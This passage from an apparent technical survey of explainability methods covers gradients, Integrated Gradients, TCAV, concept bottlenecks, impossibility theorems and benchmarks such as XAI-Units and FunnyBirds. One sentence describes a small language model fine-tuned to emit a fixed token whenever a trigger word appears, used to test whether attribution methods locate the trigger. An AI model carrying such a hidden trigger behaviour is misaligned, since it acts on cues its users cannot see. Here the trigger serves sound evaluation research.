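The zero for "x₁ is on" is also an average of opposite effects. Turning on x₁ raises the output by 1 if x₂ is off and lowers it by 1 if x₂ is on. In these two cases, the hidden-layer vector moves by (1, 0) and (1, 1), respectively. The concept direction, (1, 1/2), is halfway between these movements and matches neither of them.

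TCAV scores keep only the sign of each sensitivity, so they are 1 for "at least one on" and 0 for the other two concepts. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) criticize the score for treating negative and zero sensitivities alike. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve whose steepness, α, the analyst can set. With α = 1, the scores here become 0.75, 0.25 and 0.50. They are more concerned that in a real network, a sensitivity near zero can change sign with the choice of example images. More examples make the direction more stable, but the score can still jump.

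### Two named concepts

The hidden layer can also be written in terms of two concepts:

c₁ = h₁ − h₂ (at least one on)

c₂ = h₂ (both on)

y = c₁ − c₂

For every input, c₁ and c₂ are exactly 1 when their names are true and exactly 0 when they are false. The formula for y can now be read as the rule "at least one switch is on, but not both".

At (1, 1), c₁ contributes +1 and c₂ contributes −1, so the cancellation that Integrated Gradients did not show is now visible. This is only partly because the concepts have names. Attribution also shows the cancellation when applied to the hidden layer instead of the switches, since multiplying each hidden value by its gradient gives +2 for h₁ and −2 for h₂. But "+2 for h₁" means little to someone who doesn't know what h₁ detects.

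Setting c₂ to 0 at (1, 1) changes y from 0 to 1, which confirms that the output was 0 because the network had detected "both on". This intervention does not correspond to turning off one particular switch, because the concepts, like the hidden vectors, are the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Setting c₁ to 0 while leaving c₂ at 1 gives y = −1, which no real input produces. Together, these concept values would mean that both switches are on and that neither is. A user who intervenes has to know how the concepts are related, which is easy for two concepts but harder for 112 bird attributes.

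### A concept that leaks

Suppose the designer thinks of only one concept, "at least one on", and trains a model to predict y from it. With hard values, the model receives 1 for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so it must make the same prediction for all three. The best prediction is y = 1, so the model gets at most three of the four inputs right.

With soft values, it can do better:

| Input | True c₁ | Soft c₁ | Soft c₁ above 0.5? | Soft c₁ above 0.8? | y |
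|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | no | no | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.0 | yes | yes | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.0 | yes | yes | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.6 | yes | no | 0 |

The concept is correct for every input at the usual threshold of 0.5. But a threshold of 0.8 gives y perfectly, because the value 0.6 encodes "both on", which the check at 0.5 doesn't reveal. A single weighted sum of the hidden units, 0.1 + 0.9h₁ − 1.3h₂, can produce these values.

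*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as how much more accurate a model is than the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. For this network, the leakage is 100 − 75 = 25 percentage points. Measured as information about the label, it is 0.69 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concept is known.

A correct intervention now causes an error. At (1, 1), a user who sees 0.6 for "at least one on" may raise it to its true value, 1. The model's output then changes from 0, which was right, to 1. Trained models can behave similarly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that setting all concepts to their reference values made three kinds of model more accurate, including a hard one, but made a label-free model with continuous values much less accurate.

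The soft values in the table are made up to show the effect clearly, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model with much the same fault in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The model had to decide whether at least two of three numbers were positive, using a bottleneck with concepts for only two of them. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranked positive cases above negative ones, was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the true yes-or-no values of those two concepts.

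In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used sequential training. They first trained a concept predictor to recognize the handwritten digits 4 and 5 using only images of other digits, so the right answer was always "no". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using the predictor's probabilities. It was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The probabilities varied with each digit's appearance, which is related to whether the digit is odd.

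Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the missing information is stored separately from the part that an intervention changes. In the switch example, a designer could pass on a hard c₁ along with an unnamed number equal to h₂. The model would always be right, and correcting c₁ would no longer erase the unnamed number.

### The explanations side by side

| Explanation | What it showed | What it left out | What the analyst had to supply |
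|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The effect of a small change at one input | At (1, 0), that turning on x₂ lowers the output | A slope for the ReLU at 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | At (1, 0), that x₁ accounts for the rise from the baseline | At (1, 1), that both switches matter | A baseline and a path |
| Embedding | That (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the same to later steps | How the count affects the output | A layer and a measure of distance |
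| Concept directions | Whether the output is higher or lower, on average, with a concept | Opposite effects that cancel | Examples of each concept and a way to fit the direction |
| Concept bottleneck | The rule "at least one, but not both" | Which switch is on, and any leaked information | A complete list of concepts |

Some of these results depend on the size of the example. Switches land exactly on the bend of a ReLU because they take whole-number values. Pixels rarely land there, though rounding can cause it. Bertoin and colleagues drew random weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and ran it on a standard set of handwritten digits. The choice of slope at zero affected the training gradients for 40 percent of the draws with 32-bit numbers, the usual precision, and for none with 64-bit numbers. Few batches of images were affected.

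The probe's limit of three out of four also depends on the exact weights. *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that training would not usually find such clean ones. If the weight from x₁ to h₁ were 1.01 instead of 1, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have slightly different vectors, and a probe could identify the state of x₁ perfectly by testing whether h₁ is above 1.005. No output would change by more than 0.01, so the network would hardly use the difference that lets the probe identify x₁.

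Exact cancellation to zero is unlikely in a large network, but partial cancellation can still make an important input look minor. Describing an interaction with one score per input is equally difficult in a network of any size. The concept bottleneck benefited most from the small scale, because two concepts described the task completely and anyone could verify them. Leakage can be worse in larger models. When Mahinpei and colleagues used meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries, the advantage of soft values over hard ones grew with the number of concepts.

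## What can be proved about each kind of explanation

The two-switch network shows how explanations can fail, and proofs establish that similar failures are possible in much larger networks.

### What a score reveals about small changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that for a family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, it can be no more reliable than guessing to infer from a feature's positive score that raising the feature would raise the output. Users often make this inference.

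They treat the inference as a hypothesis test. The user picks one feature, such as the redness of the blackbird's shoulder patch, and a range around its current value. Within that range, the output might rise with redness (the first hypothesis) or fall (the second). The user sees only the attribution and chooses between the hypotheses by any rule, which may include flipping a coin. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. Flipping a fair coin scores 0.5 on each, and always rejecting scores 0 and 1. Any rule that ignores the attribution has a total of 1, and the theorem says that no rule based on the attribution can beat it:

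specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The attribution method must satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The class of possible models must include models that combine the behavior in question inside the range with piecewise linear behavior outside it, as moderate-sized ReLU networks can. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range, as a black image usually does.

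Three models with a single input x are enough to show why the theorem holds. Each is a series of straight lines between the values in the table, and the baseline is 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

When a model has only one input, completeness requires the input's score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Models A and B have the same score, although near x = 1 the output of A rises and the output of B falls. Models A and C have the same output from x = 0.9 upward but different scores, because their outputs differ at the distant baseline, x = 0. Linearity extends the example to networks with many inputs, since a network may depend on only one of them.

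Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behavior within the range and any number, some model has that behavior and receives that number as its score. So for any score, there is both a rising model and a falling model that receive it. Because their scores are the same, any rule the user follows rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability p for both models. The rule's sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

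A score of zero is no safer to rely on, as the cancelling scores in the switch network illustrated. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the scores, though it may still be true.

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they don't satisfy completeness and don't depend on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for small enough changes, a test based on the gradient can perfectly detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature. In the table, the gradients at x = 1 are 1, −1 and 1, all correct. But the gradient doesn't indicate how small the changes must be.

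For larger changes, the user can simply run the model many times. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least ε within a range of size δ. Trying n random values produces no false alarms and has this sensitivity:

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 0.92. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 0.9 requires roughly 20,000 runs.

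### Rankings that change with retraining

An accurate explanation of one network may not hold for another network trained on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study this problem in *The Attribution Impossibility* for rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. They want a ranking to be faithful, meaning that it places one feature above another whenever the model's scores do. They also want it to be stable, meaning that it is the same for every model the training procedure might produce, and to order every pair of features without ties. They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if two of the possible models score some pair in opposite orders.

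A feature ranking without ties cannot always be both faithful to the model and stable across training runs. Suppose a lender's model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. One training run produces a model that gives income the higher score, and a second run with a different random seed produces one that gives the ratio the higher score. A ranking without ties must put one of them first. If it puts income first for both models, it is stable but not faithful to the second model. If it puts the ratio first for both, it is not faithful to the first.

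The result depends on the premise that both models exist, which correlation alone does not guarantee. On a standard breast cancer dataset, Caraker and colleagues found that two tumor measurements with a correlation of 0.82 changed order only 2 percent of the time, because one was clearly more important. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, changed order 48 percent of the time. The premise is easiest to justify when two features are interchangeable, because swapping the two inputs of any model that scores them differently gives another model with the same expected error and the opposite scores.

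Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The main theorem needs no assumption beyond the premise about opposite orders. Their numerical bounds also require axioms about how training behaves, and Lean cannot verify that real software obeys them. Checking the proofs exposed two contradictions in the original axioms. However, they wrongly describe Bilodeau and colleagues' result as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when Integrated Gradients has both.

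The numerical bounds mainly concern models built from decision trees. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors that remain, so whichever of two correlated features is used first takes most of the signal they share. Under the axioms, its score is larger than the other's by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. This formula is a poor guide to the size of the effect, since it gives 5.3 at ρ = 0.9, while the researchers measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The researchers also argue informally that the ratio approaches 1 in a random forest, which trains its trees independently, as the number of trees grows.

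They have no such formula for neural networks. The theorem applies if training favors one feature in some runs and the other in others. They expect this because the initial weights are random, though part of their argument is informal. They also trained 20 small networks on the breast cancer data. Of the 435 pairs of features, 87 percent changed order more than 10 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for boosted trees. Recomputing the scores for one fixed network with different random samples made only 11 percent of pairs that unstable, so most of the instability came from differences between networks. These were SHAP estimates for a table of 30 features, and gradient maps of photographs may behave differently.

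Averaging feature scores across many models gives a more stable ranking, in which interchangeable features tie. But the average describes the training procedure and may not match any individual network. A user who needs to explain one deployed model can still get a faithful ranking for it, but retraining the model may change that ranking.

### An input that only removes noise

Some researchers expect an attribution to reveal which inputs are related to the label, as well as how the model behaves. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) use a small example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* to show that the two goals can conflict. Let the label y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let n be noise that is independent of it:

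x₁ = y + n

x₂ = n

f = x₁ − x₂ = y

For instance, x₁ could be the measured brightness of a bird's shoulder, which depends on the species and the lighting, and x₂ the brightness of the background, which depends only on the lighting. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the label perfectly. x₂ is called a suppressor because it improves the prediction even though it is unrelated to the label, and a classifier given only x₂ would do no better than chance.

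The gradient is (1, −1) for every input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that reading these weights as importance suggests that both inputs contribute equally. If y = 1 and n = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives them scores of 4 and −3.

Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that standard, any score for x₂ other than zero is an error. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that such errors undermine most of the purposes people want explanations for. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. A model may still use age, because normal blood pressure rises with it, and a doctor who sees a high score for age could mistake it for a risk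 factor. Similarly, an employer cannot tell from the score alone whether a hiring model uses an applicant's sex to discriminate or to remove the influence of sex from another input.

Deletion tests do not detect the problem. Removing x₂ makes the predictions worse, so a test that scores methods by how much accuracy drops will give a higher score to a method that credits x₂. Wilming and colleagues show that an older method called Pattern avoids the problem by using the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the example above, that covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

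The model does use x₂. If x₁ stays fixed and x₂ rises by 1, the output falls by 1. An explanation that left out x₂ would be unfaithful to the formula, and its user could not predict how the output changes when the background gets brighter and the bird does not.

Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but question what "uses" means. When the lighting changes in the world, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same. The output is therefore statistically independent of an input that the model supposedly uses.

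The disagreement is mostly about what an attribution should measure. Crediting x₂ is correct for showing how the model responds when that input alone changes, but misleading for showing what distinguishes one species from another, for which Pattern is the better tool. Confusing these two purposes can also do practical harm. *Feature salience* (2026) describes models that use a watermark only to cancel unwanted variation. A developer who saw the watermark highlighted and tried to correct the model could reduce its accuracy unnecessarily.

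The ambiguity remains even when the inputs have names. If "dark photograph" were a concept in a bottleneck, it could have a large weight for a species only because it corrects the other concept values for poor light. The earlier TCAV example with brightness has the same structure. In that example, the difference between the average vectors gives the direction (1, 0), which agrees with Pattern, instead of the classifier's (1, −1).

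### Embeddings without fixed coordinates

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different internal vectors. For example, if we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its activation becomes ten times as large, but the network's output stays the same because ReLU(10s) = 10 × ReLU(s).

Such a change can reverse which photographs look similar. Suppose that one neuron responds to red patches and another to reeds. A blackbird on a reed has the vector (1, 1), a blackbird on a wire (1, 0) and a sparrow on a reed (0, 1). The cosine similarities to the blackbird on a reed are:

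| Version of the network | Blackbird on a wire | Sparrow on a reed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Red-patch neuron × 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| Reed neuron × 10 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

All three networks compute the same function, but someone who looked only at the nearest neighbors would conclude that the second network groups pictures by bird and the third by background.

A layer without an activation function allows more freedom. If the next step multiplies its vector a by a matrix W, any invertible matrix R gives an equivalent network:

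(WR⁻¹)(Ra) = Wa

When R is a rotation, lengths and cosine similarities stay the same, but each number becomes a mixture of the old ones, so there is no reason to expect any single number to have a meaning. A ReLU acts on each number separately, so in general its neurons can be rescaled and reordered but not rotated. There is therefore more reason to expect an individual ReLU neuron to have a meaning.

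Training narrows the choice of coordinates further. A penalty on large weights, such as Hinton's, discourages extreme rescaling. But the coordinates still depend on details of training that need not have any connection to what a person would call similar.

Some readings of an embedding stay the same under these changes. Two photographs with the same vector still have the same vector afterward, and a linear probe with no limit on its weights can detect exactly the same concepts. A TCAV score, however, can change. Suppose the classifier for a concept computes 2a₁ + a₂ and the network's logit is a₁ − a₂. The concept direction (2, 1) and the gradient (1, −1) have a dot product of 1, so every picture counts as positive and the score is 1. Halving the activation a₂ and doubling the weight that follows it leaves every prediction unchanged, but the gradient becomes (1, −2). If the retrained classifier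 finds the same boundary, its direction is (2, 2), so the dot product is −2 and the score is 0. Using the difference between average vectors as the concept direction avoids this, because a rescaling changes that direction and the gradient in opposite ways, so their dot product stays the same.

In a disentangled embedding, each number corresponds to a single factor behind the data, such as a bird's color or its pose. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello and colleagues proved that no method is guaranteed to find such an embedding from unlabeled data without assumptions about the data or the model.

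The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that follow the standard normal distribution. Define two new ones:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same distribution as z₁ and z₂, but each depends on both z₁ and z₂. A process that generates photographs from z₁ and z₂ can be rewritten to generate the same photographs from u₁ and u₂. Because the method uses only the photographs, it cannot identify which pair generated them. Locatello and colleagues extended the argument to two or more independent factors that have a probability density, by allowing curved transformations as well as rotations.

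Concept bottleneck models avoid this problem by using labels, while sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity. Rotating two rarely active features usually makes both resulting values nonzero whenever either feature is present, so the sparsity penalty can favor the original pair. How well this works depends on whether the network's features are sparse.

### Concepts chosen at random

Concept labels help only if the model's concept values match them. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model computes those values from a trained network's embeddings, and researchers usually judge it by how accurately it predicts the final label. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that a model can predict the final label accurately even when its concepts are meaningless.

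Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the original logit for a class is 3a₁. Someone picks weights at random and gives the results arbitrary names:

"striped" = 2a₁ + a₂

"red wing patch" = a₁ − a₂

Adding the two concepts gives 3a₁, so a model that gives each concept a weight of 1 reproduces the original logit exactly. But its explanation, that stripes and a red patch both count in favor of the class, makes no sense.

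The general construction works in the same way. The embeddings may have d numbers but lie in a flat subspace with only m dimensions, so that a = Uz for a fixed matrix U and a shorter vector z. A random matrix P turns each embedding into K concept values, c = σ(Pa), where σ is a function that can be undone. If K is at least m, then with probability 1 the embedding can be recovered:

a = U(PU)⁺σ⁻¹(c)

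Here (PU)⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which undoes multiplication by PU. The last part of the model can use it to recover the embedding and then apply the original classifier, so every prediction stays the same. Real embeddings may lie on a curved surface instead of a flat one. In that case, a sufficiently flexible classifier can still recover them approximately from enough random concepts, and the number of concepts required grows only with the logarithm of d.

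The proof allows the final classifier to use any weights. A model that must keep most of its weights at zero, as many post-hoc models do, may be unable to carry out the reconstruction, so sparsity offers some protection.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also tried random concepts on real photographs in 100 classes. As they added more random concepts, accuracy approached that of the original network. Post-hoc models with the same number of concepts from established sources were only marginally more accurate.

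To examine the concepts directly, the researchers used computer-drawn objects from 36 classes, with known shapes, colors and textures. They replaced each model's learned final step with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. If the concept values were right, the correct rule would work at least as well as the learned one.

| Source of concept training | Concepts correct | Classes correct, learned final step | Classes correct, ideal rule |
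|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Very different pictures of the same concepts | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The last three rows use labels from existing vision models. Grounding DINO, which locates objects that match a written description, often failed to detect concepts that were present. Its 85 percent score overstates its ability to detect concepts, because answering "no" is usually right for a rare concept. With the ideal rule, its concepts identified the class barely more often than chance (about 3 percent). Models of this kind learn mainly from natural photographs, so the result might be better for real birds.

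Schmalwasser and colleagues trace unfaithful concepts, by which they mean concept values that do not match the real concepts in the task's images, to two sources. The first is a difference between the pictures used to learn a concept and those in the task. They adapt a known bound, which in simplified form is:

error on the task ≤ error on the concept pictures + ½ × difference between the two sets

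The full bound has two more terms, for the limited number of samples and for the error of the best concept predictor for both sets. The researchers treat the first as constant and the second as negligible. They estimate the difference by training a classifier to tell the two sets of embeddings apart. The estimate ranges from 0, when the classifier is wrong half the time, to 2, when it is never wrong. On the drawn objects, the estimate had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual errors. Computing the estimate requires no concept labels for the task.

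The second source is systematic errors in the labels. If a vision model labels a boat in every image that contains water, the concept predictor learns to detect water. Random errors largely cancel out during training, as the third row of the table suggests. The researchers therefore propose measuring how strongly the label errors correlate with the network's activations. This measure needs more support, because it ranks Grounding DINO as the best of the three labelers (an average correlation of 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3) even though its concepts did by far the worst under the ideal rule.

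Concept values that miss their meaning are a separate problem from leakage, and a model can have either one without the other.

### Worst cases and typical cases

A counterexample shows that an inference is invalid in general, but not how often it fails. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem requires a rule to work for every model in a large class, and training may produce only a small, well-behaved part of that class. They acknowledge this and also give an average result. For models of the form f(x) = *a*xⁿ − x, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution and a suitable baseline, a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope for between 25 and 50 percent of models.

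They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, with changes of up to 10 percent of the feature's range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, the image tests changed one pixel at a time, while most people read an attribution map by regions, which could be more reliable.

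Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 boosted-tree models on each. In 68 percent of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features changed order more than 10 percent of the time. This was true of 35 percent of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent of those with more, partly because datasets with more features have more pairs that could qualify. Boosted-tree models therefore often produce rankings that are unstable somewhere, but the survey does not show how often this affects the top-ranked features, which users care about most.

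The proofs about embeddings and concept bottlenecks give no comparable rates. The rescaling argument shows that cosine similarity can mislead, but not how badly it misleads in networks trained in the usual way. The random-concept construction shows that high accuracy does not prove a model's concepts are meaningful, though many accurate models may still have meaningful concepts. Measuring how often they do requires experiments in which researchers know the right answer.

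## Testing attributions where the right answer is known

Researchers can know the right attribution in advance if they build the model or the data themselves. If they set a network's weights by hand, they can calculate from its formula how much each input matters, but test results from such a network may not carry over to trained ones. They can test ordinary trained networks if they build the data so that only one region of each picture contains information about the label. An accurate network must then use that region, but it may also respond to other regions in ways that never change its predictions.

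### Networks built by hand

*XAI-Units* is modeled on unit testing, in which programmers test one small piece of software at a time. Most of its hand-built networks have a single kind of behavior and come with synthetic data that triggers it. Where a correct score exists, the researchers calculated it by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero. They then measured each method's mean squared error on 1,000 examples.

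They tested three gradient-based methods, as well as methods that change the inputs and observe the output. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values by adding the features in random orders, and KernelSHAP estimates them by fitting a linear model. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input.

| Behavior | Input × gradient | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
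|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Conflict | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Meaningful zero | 11.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical AND | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Logical OR | 3.29 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

In the conflict test, one feature cancels the effect of another. For example, a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. In the hand-built network, the cancellation reduces the hidden layer's gradients to zero, so the gradient-based methods give both features a score of zero. On ordinary trained networks, the error of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT fell to 0.06. The researchers suspect that training spreads the cancellation over several neurons, so some signal gets through. If so, the hand-built network exaggerated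 how badly these methods fail when features conflict.

Input times gradient always gives a score of zero to an input whose value is zero, even when that value matters a great deal to the prediction, as a heart rate of 0 does. The other methods can use a reference value other than zero.

In the interaction test, one feature sets the weight of another. Suppose the output is the salary multiplied by 1 for young clients and by 3 for old ones, so an old client with a salary of 2 gets an output of 6. Shapley values assign 4 to the salary and 2 to the age group when the reference is a young client with a salary of 0. This division is reasonable, but it would count as an error if the answer key assigned all 6 to the salary. The small error of Shapley sampling may therefore come from a different definition of importance.

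*XAI-Units* has no correct scores for sudden changes in slope, so it measures how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly. On trained networks, this measure was about 97 for input times gradient, 18 for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and 1 for Shapley sampling. The gradient-based scores are therefore unstable, but they may still be faithful, because the slope of the network itself can change suddenly. The paper's example is ReLU(x − 100), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 100.

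The tests also exposed a software bug. DeepLIFT had an average error of 63 on a network in which some features raise every class score equally and so cannot affect the prediction. The researchers traced the error to Captum, a widely used library, which applied a normalization step to the softmax probabilities instead of the logits. When the step was applied to the logits, the error was zero.

For text, they fine-tuned a small language model to reply with one fixed token whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. On the version that responded most reliably, deleting one token at a time located the trigger with a perfect score of 1.00. Shapley sampling scored 0.67 and Integrated Gradients 0.04, perhaps because the straight path between two tokens passes through vectors that represent no token. On a less reliable version, no method scored above 0.08.

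### Pictures with the label in one place

The same researchers pasted shapes and dinosaurs onto textured backgrounds, with every combination equally common. On convolutional networks, 94 to 96 percent of the attribution fell on the object, compared with 68 to 71 percent on vision transformers. They suggest that transformers use a wider area of the image because attention can combine any two patches. Alternatively, the attribution methods may work less well on transformers, and this test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

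BlockMNIST, a dataset from *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021), provides a clearer test. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a square crossed by lines, which is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The networks classified 99.99 percent of new images correctly, and blacking out the block with the square changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the plain gradient highlighted both blocks in fully connected and convolutional networks alike.

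Shah and colleagues use the term "feature leakage" for when the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. To test the idea, they trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top. The gradients then highlighted only the top block.

Shah and colleagues also studied a simpler task with ten numbers as input. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the label, and the other nine are 0. A trained network with one hidden layer had equally large gradients for all five positions, although only one of them gives the label in each example. They proved that an infinitely wide network of this kind can separate the classes by the largest possible margin and still have this fault.

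The gradient describes the network correctly, since drawing part of a digit over the square could change the logit. But most users want to know which parts of the actual image mattered, so a highlighted square would mislead them. Multiplying the gradient by the input would solve the problem in the ten-number task, where every position without the signal contains 0, but not reliably in BlockMNIST, where the square is made of bright lines.

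BlockMNIST mainly compares networks rather than attribution methods. When Shah and colleagues trained the same networks to resist adversarial changes to the image, the gradients highlighted only the digit. How well the plain gradient works as an explanation therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, even when accuracy is the same.

Domeniconi and colleagues applied ten attribution methods to four networks trained on their images of shapes hidden in crowded scenes. They scored each attribution map by its cosine similarity to a mask of the shape. They used these results to rank evaluation metrics instead of attribution methods. Average drop, which measures how much confidence the network loses when it sees only the highlighted pixels, agreed least with the known answer.

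Cosine similarity with the mask favors maps that fill the whole shape. If a network recognizes a triangle from a corner that makes up one ninth of the triangle's pixels, a map that marks exactly that corner scores √(1/9), or 0.33. A map that fills the triangle evenly scores 1, though it is less faithful.

### Removing parts from a drawn bird

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoided this problem by measuring the right answer on each trained network. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which give 2,592 possible birds, and chose 50 of them as species. To find out how much a beak matters, they drew the same scene without it and recorded how far the logit fell. They also removed random parts from half of the training images so that a bird without a beak would be familiar to the network.

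For each image, Hesse and colleagues add up the attribution within each part and compare the order of the five totals with the order of the measured effects. The "order" score in the table below is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0.5 for random guesses. The overall score also reflects whether the highlighted parts are enough to identify the species and whether the map changes correctly when the user asks about a different species. RISE, one of the methods in the table, covers random areas of the image and records the output.

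| Method | VGG16, order | VGG16, overall | ResNet-50, order | ResNet-50, overall | Transformer, order | Transformer, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Input × gradient | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

The two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and the transformer each identified at least 98 percent of the birds, but Grad-CAM came first overall on VGG16 and third on the transformer. Integrated Gradients had the best average overall score, but its order score was the highest of the four only on ResNet-50, where the differences were small. Retraining a network changed the order score by up to 0.03 in the cases Hesse and colleagues checked.

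BagNet had the best overall score of the 24 combinations of network and method, at 0.90. This network classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, so a map with one score per location describes its computation well. Even BagNet had an order score of only 0.76. Hesse and colleagues conclude that existing methods often find the important areas but are poor at showing which matters most.

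Part of the error may come from the reference importance scores, which are measured by removing one part at a time. This works well if the network treats the parts separately, which Hesse and colleagues state as an assumption. If the beak and the tail can each identify a species on their own, removing either may hardly lower the logit, and both will then appear unimportant. Grad-CAM and RISE may also be at a disadvantage because their maps are coarse and the parts are small.

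### From birds to outlines and tables

The framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extends this approach to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable species. They then converted each outline into a time series by measuring the distance from the bird's center to successive points on its edge. For tabular data, they trained a network on three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is "yes" if

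0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The study tested nine attribution methods, though not every method on every kind of data. Its overlap score is 1 when the attribution has the same distribution as the right answer. For images, the study also used a version of AUC that measures how well an attribution map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 as chance.

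| Method | Silhouettes, overlap | Silhouettes, AUC | Table, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

LIME ranked last by overlap and first by AUC on the silhouettes. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of the picture, which a separate program had identified beforehand. That program easily separates a white bird from a black background, which is enough for a high AUC. The differences in overlap are too small to support a ranking, since the gradient-based methods' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.43 across images.

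The plain gradient's near-perfect result on the table has a simple explanation. The researchers defined a feature's importance as the change in output when the feature falls by one step:

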